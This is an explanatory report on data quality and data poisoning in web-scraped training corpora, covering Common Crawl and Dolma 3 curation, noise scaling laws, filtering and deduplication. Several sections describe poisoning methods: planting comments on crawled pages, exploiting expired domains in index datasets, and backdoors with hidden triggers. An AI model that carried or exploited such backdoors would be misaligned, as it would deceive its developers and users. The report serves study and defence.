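# Data poisoning and data quality in web-scraped and third-party training data

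## Where training data comes from and who can change it

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data on purpose so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is possible because AI developers write very little of the data their models learn from. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text, and it needs trillions of words to do this well, far more than any staff could write or even read. Developers therefore download archives of web pages and datasets that other groups have built, license databases, call APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another), pay contractors for examples and ratings, and log what their users do. Makers of robots and self-driving cars add recordings from cameras and other sensors. People other than the developer decide what nearly all of this material contains.

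Much scraped web data is also low quality. Web pages contain spam, leftover navigation menus, garbled tables and mistakes, which can make a model less capable even when no one meant harm. Data quality and poisoning belong in one discussion because both depend on the steps between a page's publication and the finished model, and on who controls each step.

### From a web page to pretraining

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents every stage of building a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the models learn to predict text using a corpus called Dolma 3.

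When a hobbyist publishes a web page about adjusting bicycle brakes, the first outsider to collect it may well be Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that its crawler finds pages by following links from other sites and reading the sitemaps that sites publish. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the crawler gives priority to pages near the core of the web's link structure. It also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. The raw page then goes into an archive file that nobody can change afterwards, so if the hobbyist later corrects a mistake, the archived copy still has it. A new crawl comes out about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest one collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million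 hosts in two weeks.

The next step is curation, which turns raw pages into a training corpus by extracting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing them. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last from the end of 2024. Many were repeat crawls of the same page. Software first stripped out the HTML code and kept the text. Simple rules then removed pages that were from blocklisted sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced the count to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. The pipeline keeps the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies, so the last person to make a small edit to the brake page before the final crawl in effect decides which wording the model reads. A further pass cut repeated boilerplate from the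 remaining pages and left 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the starting number.

The model doesn't train on all of these surviving pages. A classifier sorts them into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, and a mixing step sets how often each band appears in training. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the mix excludes the worst 40% of a topic and includes the best 5% seven times. Only 3.15 billion Common Crawl documents contributed to the final mix.

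The table shows the makeup of Dolma 3. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of one. For example, "brakes" might be a single token, while "unadjustable" might be split into three ("un", "adjust" and "able").

| Source | Documents in the pool | Share of pool documents | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 9.67 billion | 97% | 76.1% |
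| Academic PDFs | 101 million | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 167 million | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Web pages with mathematics | 21.4 million | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Preprints with their LaTeX source | 3.95 million | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.67 million | 0.067% | 0.04% |

Wikipedia is prominent in research on poisoning, and it is a rounding error here. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, make this point against earlier work, which had mostly looked at a few well-known sources. The unit of counting matters, though. Academic papers are long, so they supply 1% of the documents and nearly 14% of the training tokens, and "97% Common Crawl" falls to about three quarters once one counts what the model actually read. (The mathematics pages also come out of Common Crawl, so the true share is slightly higher.)

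*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes much the same steps for web data as Dolma 3, but with a different extraction tool and with Chinese pages kept alongside English ones. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive. The companies with the strongest models run their own crawlers and don't publish their data mixes, so we can only guess whether their proportions resemble Dolma 3's.

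According to Graf and colleagues, site owners decide who may post on a page, the crawler's operator decides what to capture, and the developer decides what to keep during curation. Graf and colleagues multiply the probabilities of getting past each stage to obtain the chance that content planted on a web page ends up in the final training corpus, which may be called the inclusion probability. An attacker has little or no direct control over any of these stages, but a stranger can comment on the brake page without access to the developer's systems.

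### The later stages of training

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained theirs on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then gave it 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, such as when a program confirms that its solution to a maths problem is right.

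The data mix changes between pretraining and midtraining. Only 22.5% of the midtraining mix is ordinary Common Crawl text, taken from the pages with the highest quality scores, and much of the rest is the output of other language models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) separates pretraining from later stages by who can tamper with the data, since anyone on the web can reach pretraining data but poisoning later stages requires access that ordinary web users lack.

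*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) notes in its survey of attacks that companies collect data from their users for preference training. Earlier researchers had already proposed inserting manipulated pairs of answers into preference datasets. If a company trains on its users' ratings, someone with an ordinary account can tamper with the training data, though only to a limited extent if the company screens what it collects.

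### Other sources, and who holds the copy

Material that doesn't come through a general web crawl raises the same questions about who can add to or change it, who checks it, and whether the developer has a copy of the data or only links to it. The table describes the usual arrangement, though individual contracts and datasets differ.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who checks it | What the developer holds |
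|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | Site owners and anyone they allow to post | Site moderators, if there are any; then the developer's filters | A copy |
| Datasets in the form of address lists | Whoever controls each address on the day of download | The maintainer, at the time of listing | Addresses, until it downloads the content |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteer editors | A dated snapshot |
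| Other groups' datasets | The original writers and every group that processed the text | The group that published the dataset | A copy |
| Licensed databases | The vendor and the vendor's own suppliers | The vendor | Usually a copy, under contract |
| APIs | The service's operator and whoever feeds the service | The operator | Whatever it saved from each request |
| Contractors' work | Individual workers, with whatever tools they use | The contracting firm, and the developer by sampling | A copy |
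| User feedback | Account holders | The developer | Its own logs |
| Sensor recordings | Whoever controls the device or the scene in front of it | The operator and the people who label the recordings | A copy |

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes datasets that a curator publishes as a snapshot, such as Common Crawl, from datasets that consist of an index, such as LAION-5B, which lists five billion image addresses with a caption for each. LAION-5B's maintainers don't distribute the images, which would take several hundred terabytes to store. Copyright and privacy give maintainers of such datasets further reasons not to distribute images. Each user therefore downloads the images months or years after the maintainers looked at them, from whoever owns the addresses by then. If a domain has expired and someone else has bought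 it, the new owner chooses the image, while the caption in the index stays the same.

A snapshot removes that gap in time but creates a smaller problem. Carlini and colleagues note that Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average. But a snapshot taken before editors undo the vandalism preserves it for everyone who downloads that snapshot.

Developers who use other groups' datasets have difficulty with provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who has changed it since. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the public repository for the corpus, holds only the Common Crawl and PDF text and refers readers to other repositories for everything else. The encyclopedia text comes from *Dolma* (2024), the institute's earlier corpus of web pages, papers, code, books and social media. Ettinger and colleagues took the preprints from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, where they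 had come from another called RedPajama, and the text dates from April 2023 at the latest. Somebody could have altered a file at any step, and a developer who uses the data mostly has to trust the people who handled it earlier.

Fewer people can change data that comes from vendors and contractors. The contract also gives the developer someone to hold responsible, but the developer can't tell from it whether the records are true.

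### Bad data, poisoned data and bad search results

Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice about bicycle brakes, and the advice traces back to the web. This could have happened in several ways, which require different fixes.

Errors on a hobbyist's cycling page are a case of accidental low quality if the hobbyist got a figure wrong or the extraction software scrambled a table. Posting the same false instruction under hundreds of cycling pages in the hope that future models will learn it is data poisoning. A model trained on either kind of page can repeat the error, but the difference in intent matters technically. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, while a tiny amount of adversarial error is enough to cause targeted mistakes. An attacker's errors all push the model toward the same mistake, whereas accidental errors tend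 to vary and partly cancel out.

The model may also have learned nothing false. Many assistants search the web while they answer, and this one may have just opened the brake page and repeated what it found there. In that case, the error came from retrieval rather than training data. OpenAI gives site owners separate settings for the two uses, so a site can allow the crawler that serves ChatGPT's search results and block the one that collects training data. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Few owners seem to make such choices. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that about 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample had rules for named AI crawlers.

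Correcting the page fixes retrieval once the search index updates, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on the old text. Graf and colleagues warn that fixing such a model may require retraining it from scratch. A rough test is to turn off web search and ask again. If the false advice persists, retrieval isn't the cause, though the model may have generated the claim without having learned it from any page.

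### What attackers want

Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of label flipping, in which the attacker swaps correct labels in the training set for wrong ones and overall performance drops. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls this an attack on availability and distinguishes it from attacks on integrity, which plant one particular behaviour in the model and leave its other behaviour unchanged. General damage is the easiest to notice because the developer's routine tests will show it.

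A planted belief or preference is harder to notice. The model works normally but favors the attacker's position whenever a certain subject comes up, whoever is asking. Graf and colleagues used pairs of rivals such as Citroën and Renault in their experiments. They took two statements that were identical except that the names were swapped, and checked which one the model rated more likely. A model with no preference would score 50%. Their unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%, so a slight preference can't be attributed to poisoning without comparing the model to a clean one of the same size.

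A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a style of writing or, in images, a pattern too faint for people to see. Without the trigger, the model performs as well as a clean one, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can test for a long time without finding the backdoor.

Published classifications of poisoning attacks don't match exactly. The 2023 edition of the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning separately. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers who work on classifiers call an attack "targeted" if it changes the classification of a specific label. Graf and colleagues count a model that produces nonsense in response to certain phrases as degraded quality, although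 it has a backdoor by the definition above. It is more useful to ask whether the behaviour depends on a trigger, because that determines how anyone could detect the behaviour.

### Measuring poison and its effects

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; lower is better. For each token in a passage, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

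perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers can use perplexity to check whether bad data has hurt a model, or to detect gibberish in text, because gibberish has a high perplexity under any competent model.

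The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a fine-tuning attack in which 20 of 440 training samples contain the trigger, a rate of 4.5%. For pretraining, researchers usually count tokens, and the choice of unit can change the rate a lot. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments that averaged 37.5 words. If every page had 1,000 words and one page in a thousand contained such a comment, the poison rate would be 0.1% by documents and roughly 0.004% by tokens.

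The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If a tester sends 200 prompts with the trigger and the model misbehaves on 170, the rate is 85%. This rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also sends the same prompts without the trigger. For example, if the planted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, a model that never learned to refuse will have a high rate even if the trigger has no effect.

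## What noisy or corrupted data costs a model

Carlini and colleagues noted that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data. How much that error harms performance depends on how much other text the model is trained on, so estimates of the harm start from the relation between performance and training set size.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the standard version of this relation in 2022 from more than 400 language models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 5 billion to 400 billion tokens. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same project:

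L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to their training runs.

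Hoffmann and colleagues' constants include A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the three terms of the loss are 0.18, 0.25 and 1.69, which gives a loss of about 2.12 and a perplexity of about 8.4. If half the training text taught the model nothing, the loss would rise by only about 0.05, which may help explain why moderate noise does so little visible damage.

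### A number for data quality

The Chinchilla law treats all tokens alike. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality, Q, a number from 0 to 1 for the usable information in a corpus:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

With fully clean data, Q is 1 and the law reduces to Chinchilla's. (Anyone who looks up the paper should know that it prints the Chinchilla exponents with minus signs in the denominators, which would make the loss grow with more data. This is a slip.)

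The argument for the new term is that a noisy corpus acts like a smaller clean one. The effective sample size is the number of clean tokens that would train a model as well as the D noisy ones do. Suppose it equals D × Q^k. Substituting this for D in the Chinchilla data term gives B/(D^β Q^(βk)), so γ = βk. Subramanyam and colleagues write γ for both k and βk, which causes problems when they interpret their results.

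They derive k from two classical results in statistics. The token-noise lemma covers measurements with random Gaussian error. The information in each measurement is inversely proportional to the variance of its error, so if Q is the baseline variance divided by the actual variance, the effective sample size is D × Q. The label-flip lemma covers yes-or-no labels, a fraction η of which are flipped at random. Correcting for the flipped labels makes the estimates noisier, which reduces the effective sample size to D × (1 − 2η)². A wrong label does more harm than a missing one because it points towards the wrong answer, and when half the labels are wrong, the labels carry no information.

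With 10% corruption, 300 billion tokens are equivalent to 270 billion clean tokens under the token-noise lemma and 192 billion under the label-flip lemma, since (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the token-noise reduction would add about 0.008 to the loss and raise perplexity by less than 1%. The label-flip reduction would add about 0.033 and raise perplexity by about 3%. Subramanyam and colleagues approximate the label-flip factor by Q², which would give 243 billion tokens. When Q is close to 1, the factor is nearer to Q⁴, so their lemma implies a larger reduction in effective data than their approximation does. Neither lemma is about next-token prediction, and they only suggest what form a law might take.

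To use the law, a developer also has to estimate Q. Subramanyam and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The simpler is to take one minus the share of corrupted data, which a developer could estimate by checking a random sample. The other sets Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is a "deficiency" score that can combine noise, poor coverage, repetition and machine-written text, each with its own weight. The second method is more flexible, but the developer has to choose the weights by judgement or from small trial runs, so two developers could give the same corpus different values of Q. Oddly, deficiency also adds up when independent datasets are merged, so merging two corpora that each have Δ = 0.1 lowers Q from 0.90 to 0.82 even though the share of bad text hasn't changed.

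### Noise in translation pairs and web text

Subramanyam and colleagues tested the law with the simpler estimator. They trained one kind of model to translate English into German and another to predict web text from C4, a filtered corpus built from Common Crawl. For each task they used three amounts of data and corrupted 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50% of the samples. They ran each setup on three random draws of the data, for 126 runs in total. They corrupted a translation sample by replacing half of its tokens with blank padding, and a C4 sample by swapping half of its tokens for random ones from the vocabulary.

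The table gives the loss on clean test data, averaged over the three draws.

| Training data | No noise | 10% of samples noised | 50% of samples noised | Rise in perplexity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, 0.1 billion tokens | 4.40 | 4.46 | 4.70 | 35% |
| C4, 1 billion tokens | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.95 | 14% |
| C4, 10 billion tokens | 3.58 | 3.59 | 3.67 | 9% |
| Translation, 0.5 million pairs | 1.85 | 1.87 | 2.10 | 28% |
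| Translation, 1 million pairs | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.79 | 25% |
| Translation, 2 million pairs | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 12% |

Noise hurt most where data was scarce. The quantity of text also mattered far more than its cleanliness. Training on 10 billion tokens with noise added to half the samples produced a much better model than training on 1 billion clean tokens.

The exponent k, which relates effective data to quality, is the fitted γ divided by β. For C4, γ was 0.401 and β was 0.396, so k is about 1.01 and effective data shrinks about as fast as quality. For translation, γ was 0.173 and k is about 0.69, so effective data shrinks more slowly than quality. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that it shrinks more slowly in both cases, perhaps because language is redundant and a model can still learn from a damaged sample. They base this on both γ values being well below 1, without dividing by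 β.

On C4, the effective amount of data was proportional to the share of untouched samples. The noised samples were worth roughly nothing, even though half the tokens in each were unchanged. Random words in the middle of a sentence apparently do enough harm to cancel out the benefit of the words around them. Noised translation pairs were more useful. By the fitted law, each kept about a quarter of its value when half the pairs were noised. This may be because blank padding removes information without adding anything false.

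The fitted law also underestimates the damage at 10 billion tokens. It implies that noising half the samples should add 0.050 to the loss, but the measured increase was 0.087. The damage shrank more slowly with extra data than the law predicts, which makes it risky to extrapolate to corpora of several trillion tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues measured the same C4 models on unseen text and fit the law again, which they describe as out-of-sample validation. γ fell from 0.401 to 0.337, while β hardly changed. They don't report an error for losses predicted in advance. They also used only one model size per task, so the experiments can't show whether noise harms a large model more or less than a small one. γ was stable only at sensible learning rates (the size of the adjustments a model makes at each training step). At a rate that was much too low, it dropped to 0.037, because an undertrained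 model has learned too little for noise to do much harm.

### Gibberish, and runs that fail

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, studied noise that appears as separate sequences rather than within ordinary text. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, on web text plus sequences of random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. They explain this by assuming that random sequences and real sentences never share the same context. Under that assumption, a model can learn that any token may follow random ones without changing its predictions after a normal sentence. Part of the increase in loss came from training on less clean text, since the gap narrowed when they compared models that had trained for the same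 number of steps on clean text.

Ru and colleagues also measured accuracy on four text classification tasks, using a simple linear classifier on top of each model. The clean model averaged 71.2% and the model with 20% noise averaged 71.3%. They argue that loss is still a poor guide to usefulness, because noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens gave a lower loss than the same amount of uniform noise but an accuracy of only 69.8%. The evidence for this is weak, because when they used a small neural network as the classifier, the model with concentrated noise scored 71.1%, slightly above the model with uniform noise.

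Gibberish can still do harm that average losses don't show. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that noise can make a training run diverge, meaning that the loss shoots up and stays up. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeated each setting with 20 random seeds, and counted the runs that diverged. No run on clean data diverged. Of four runs of a 1.3 billion parameter model with 15% noise that differed only in their seeds, two diverged.

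Ru and colleagues had drawn random tokens from the whole vocabulary, but Zhang and colleagues found that noise drawn from only a few tokens was far more harmful. Which few tokens they used hardly mattered. Inserting noise between genuine tokens was worse than overwriting them. Web pages contain similar repetitive noise, such as file hashes, which use only digits and a few letters. Deeper models failed more often. With 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, 15% of runs diverged at a noise rate of 5%. Making models wider had little effect.

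Zhang and colleagues did not normalise the quantities from which a model computes its attention scores, a common way to keep those scores from growing too large, so models that use this method may be sturdier. Their runs also covered only about 5 billion tokens each, which makes them weak evidence about the risk over a full training run. Even so, a formula such as Subramanyam and colleagues' describes only the runs that finish properly. The probability of a failed run is a separate harm, and it seems to grow with the model's depth, while the average damage from noise shrinks with more data.

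Attention scores can help show whether a training run diverged because of noisy data or a learning rate that was too high. Runs became unstable once the maximum score passed about 1,800 when the cause was noise, and about 4,000 when it was the learning rate. A developer whose run fails can use this difference to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

### How damage grows with the poison rate

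Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how general performance declines as the poison rate, which they call ε, goes up. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

Halder and colleagues used models that followed the design of Ai2's OLMo family and had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. They trained them on C4, with budgets of 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. The poisoned data consisted of short chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with either random characters or a French translation of an English document. The researchers inserted these chats between clean documents without changing the documents. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, token budget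 and training schedule.

Halder and colleagues measured the side effects on ordinary text, not whether the trigger worked, although the setup resembles a backdoor attack. They used higher poison rates than is usual in research on attacks because they were looking for general damage.

They found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows. If a is 1, twice as much poison does twice the damage, and if a is 2, it does four times the damage. Halder and colleagues found no single value that fits every model. In their plots, a starts near 1 early in training, then rises above 1 in the larger models and falls towards 0 in the smaller ones. At the end of the training budget, both a and C were higher for larger models. When there is very little poison, a larger a reduces the damage because ε^a is smaller, but a larger C increases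 it, so one can't tell from the exponent alone whether large models are more fragile.

The quality-aware law would give a = 1. If Q is 1 − ε and ε is small, Q^(−γ) − 1 is close to γε, so the damage should be proportional to the amount of poison. Subramanyam and colleagues' own C4 results differ somewhat from this. Going from 10% to 20% noised samples multiplied the added loss by about 1.9 at 0.1 billion tokens, 2.5 at 1 billion and 2.8 at 10 billion, which corresponds to exponents of about 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5. These exponents are rough because they come from two noise levels, and the differences at 10 billion tokens are tiny, but the exponent seems to rise with the amount of training, as it did in Halder and colleagues' larger models.

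### Why smooth training predicts a square

Halder and colleagues prove that under standard assumptions a should be exactly 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its loss on clean text is θ²/2, and its loss on poison is (θ − 1)²/2. Training only on clean text would give θ = 0, and training only on poison would give θ = 1. With a share ε of poison, the combined loss is (1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = ε. The parameter moves in proportion to the share of poison, but because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises by only ε²/2. At 1% poison the increase is 0.00005, and at 2% it is four times as much.

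The same reasoning works for billions of parameters, provided that the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a minimum where the loss rises in every direction. Halder and colleagues call this the analyticity barrier. A true non-integer exponent is therefore possible only if some of these assumptions fail.

In heavy-tailed data, a few rare examples have very large values, and a model can't learn the right answer without them. Halder and colleagues analyse a form of linear regression in which the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails. Their learner clips extreme values at a threshold τ to limit the effect of poisoned data. A low threshold discards useful information from the rare clean examples, and this error shrinks as τ^(−(q−1)) when τ rises. A high threshold gives the poison more influence, in proportion to ετ, where ε is the amount of poison.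 The best threshold is proportional to ε^(−1/q), and the damage then grows as ε^(2 − 2/q).

The exponent is 1 when q is 2 and 1.5 when q is 4, and it approaches 2 as the tails get lighter.

This result assumes that the learner has plenty of examples for every parameter. If it has only a few, a single poisoned example can affect a parameter that has almost no clean data to outweigh it. The error in that parameter is of order τ², and ε determines only how many parameters are affected. The damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)), which for q = 2 is the square root of ε. Ignoring constants, a poison rate of 0.01% would cause damage of 0.01 when data is scarce, compared with 0.0001 when it is ample. Simulations of the regression model matched both exponents, and the measured exponent for q = 2 fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as data became scarcer relative to parameters.

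### From regression to language models

Halder and colleagues proved these results for the regression model and present their account of language models as a hypothesis. They propose that limited training time has the same effect as the clipping threshold. Late in training, a model has already learned the directions in which its loss curves steeply but has barely moved along the nearly flat ones. With longer training, it learns more of the clean signal in the flat directions, but the poison can also shift its parameters further.

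This produces the power law only if a model has very many nearly flat directions, the clean signal and the poison both spread across them in particular ways, and the optimiser's settings stay roughly fixed over the period in question. Halder and colleagues tested one of these assumptions by estimating the curvature of a 168-million-parameter model after 3 billion training tokens. They found the heavy tail that their theory requires, with an exponent of about 0.33, but they haven't yet tested most of the other assumptions.

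Another difficulty is that the regression learner adjusts its threshold to the amount of poison, but nobody chooses the length of a training run this way. Halder and colleagues compared their models after equal amounts of training. For a fixed training length, their formula for language models contains only terms in ε and ε². The non-integer exponent appears when training gets longer as the poison rate falls, and they assume their runs happened to be near the right length.

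A simpler explanation for part of the data is that damage is the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε², which can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 over a limited range of poison rates. Poisoning produces a term in ε if the token budget stays the same, because the model trains on fewer clean tokens. Stopping training before the model reaches the minimum would also produce one, but Halder and colleagues argue that this can't account for the exponents in their stronger models. Experiments over a wider range of poison rates would help settle the matter. The sum doesn't explain the exponents below 1 in the small models unless some of the terms partly cancel out.

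### Artificial noise and real web pages

All these experiments control the amount of damage by creating it artificially. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) tests a warm-up stage on artificial sequences before pretraining. It calls the corruption of whole samples "a controlled proxy for real web noise". It also tests finer kinds of corruption, such as shuffled tokens, and real text from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus that a separate model divides into cleaner and noisier parts. Using real text is the most realistic approach, but the results depend on what the separate model labels as noisy.

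Random noise does occur on the web, and Ru and colleagues trace it to decoding errors, neglected websites and anti-crawling measures. Zhang and colleagues wanted to use real examples of this noise, but collecting enough of them would have taken too much computing power. However, filters like Dolma 3's should already catch much of this gibberish, so the low-quality text that survives is more likely to be readable, such as advertising and articles with little content.

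To support their choice of noise, Subramanyam and colleagues used another model to show that corrupted samples differ in meaning from the originals, and that the difference grows almost linearly with the noise level. This shows that replacing words at random destroys meaning, but not that a badly written page does the same kind of harm. Their clean baseline was ordinary C4, and Ru and colleagues cite earlier work that found plenty of low-quality content in it. Q = 1 in these experiments therefore means ordinary filtered web text, so developers can't use the law to predict how much a model would improve if C4 were cleaned further.

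Held-out loss can also miss factual errors, because it measures how well a model predicts typical web text, whether or not that text is true. If hundreds of fluent cycling pages repeat the same wrong instruction about brakes, a model that learns it may predict other web pages just as well as before, and no term in these laws would reflect the error.

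## How choosing, filtering and mixing sources changes what a model can do

Researchers test whether stricter filtering or additional sources make a model more capable by training identical models on different corpora and giving them the same tests. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a public competition in *DataComp-LM*. They released 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and fixed the training recipe at several sizes, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so that entrants could change only the data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to test the steps of the pipeline that produced their own corpus, training more than 70 models.

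Researchers mostly compare the resulting models on multiple-choice tests. MMLU has exam questions on many academic subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. ARC has school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene. Li and colleagues also average 22 tasks into a score called Core, on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

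### How much the choice of corpus matters

Li and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 138 billion tokens from a different older corpus. The model trained on C4 scored 34.2 on Core, compared with 35.0 for the first version of Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb had the highest score although it contains only filtered web pages, while Dolma and RedPajama also include Wikipedia and other reputable sources.

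Their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, did much better. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of it answered 50.8% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the educational pages that Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb. A model trained on half as many tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 38.3%, so the better selection more than made up for having half the text.

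To check whether the filter simply picks out pages that contain the test questions, Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages with an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and trained again. The MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. A subtler problem is that, according to *OLMoE* (2024), DCLM-Baseline was developed through a series of trials that targeted MMLU and similar tests. The paper gives this as the reason a mix based on DCLM-Baseline clearly beat a later version of Dolma, especially on MMLU.

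The finished Olmo 3 models differ from other models in much more than data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the Dolma 3 corpus. The small trials used to design the corpus are more informative.

### Extraction and simple rules

Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found that these keep too many menus and too much boilerplate. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models to compare extraction methods. The model trained on Common Crawl's own text scored 20.7 on Core, while those trained on text from the stricter extraction programs resiliparse and trafilatura scored 24.1 and 24.5. They chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

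Language identification comes next, usually with a small classifier that estimates how likely a page is to be in English. Penedo and colleagues keep pages that score at least 0.65. Other rules use surface features of the text. C4's rules removed every line without final punctuation, every page with a curly bracket and every page with a word from a list of bad words. When Penedo and colleagues tested these rules, the punctuation rule improved HellaSwag scores more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules combined improved scores more than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%, so Penedo and colleagues adopted those instead.

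To find gentler rules, they computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same crawl, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse one. They found 16 candidate rules and kept 3. The new rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end with punctuation, if duplicated lines make up at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

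The rules also have to suit the source. Some of the 238 million PDFs that Ai2's crawler collected for Dolma 3 contained personal information. A conference paper and a bank statement can both give someone's name and employer, but only the paper's authors meant to publish those details. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used one language model to look for personal information and another to identify the document type. Rules that combined the two results removed 4.9% of the documents remaining at that stage.

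### Why removing every copy can backfire

Duplicates waste training time and make a model more likely to memorise text. Identical pages are easy to find, but near-copies require a method such as MinHash. Penedo and colleagues break each page into overlapping sequences of five words and apply 112 hash functions. Each function turns every sequence into a number, and the software records the smallest one. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity s, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two pages combined. The software then puts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treats the pages as copies if all 8 numbers match in any group. The probability of this is

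P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Pages with a similarity of 0.5 match about 5% of the time. At 0.75 they match 77% of the time, and at 0.9 they almost always do.

Removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their crawls, working backwards from the newest. This took out up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained on text with all the copies left in. They then trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl, one on the 10% that had survived and one on the text that had been removed, and the removed text gave the better model. The surviving text had more advertising and incoherent lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages stay online for years and turn up again in later crawls, while junk pages vanish. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4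 trillion and produced a much better model.

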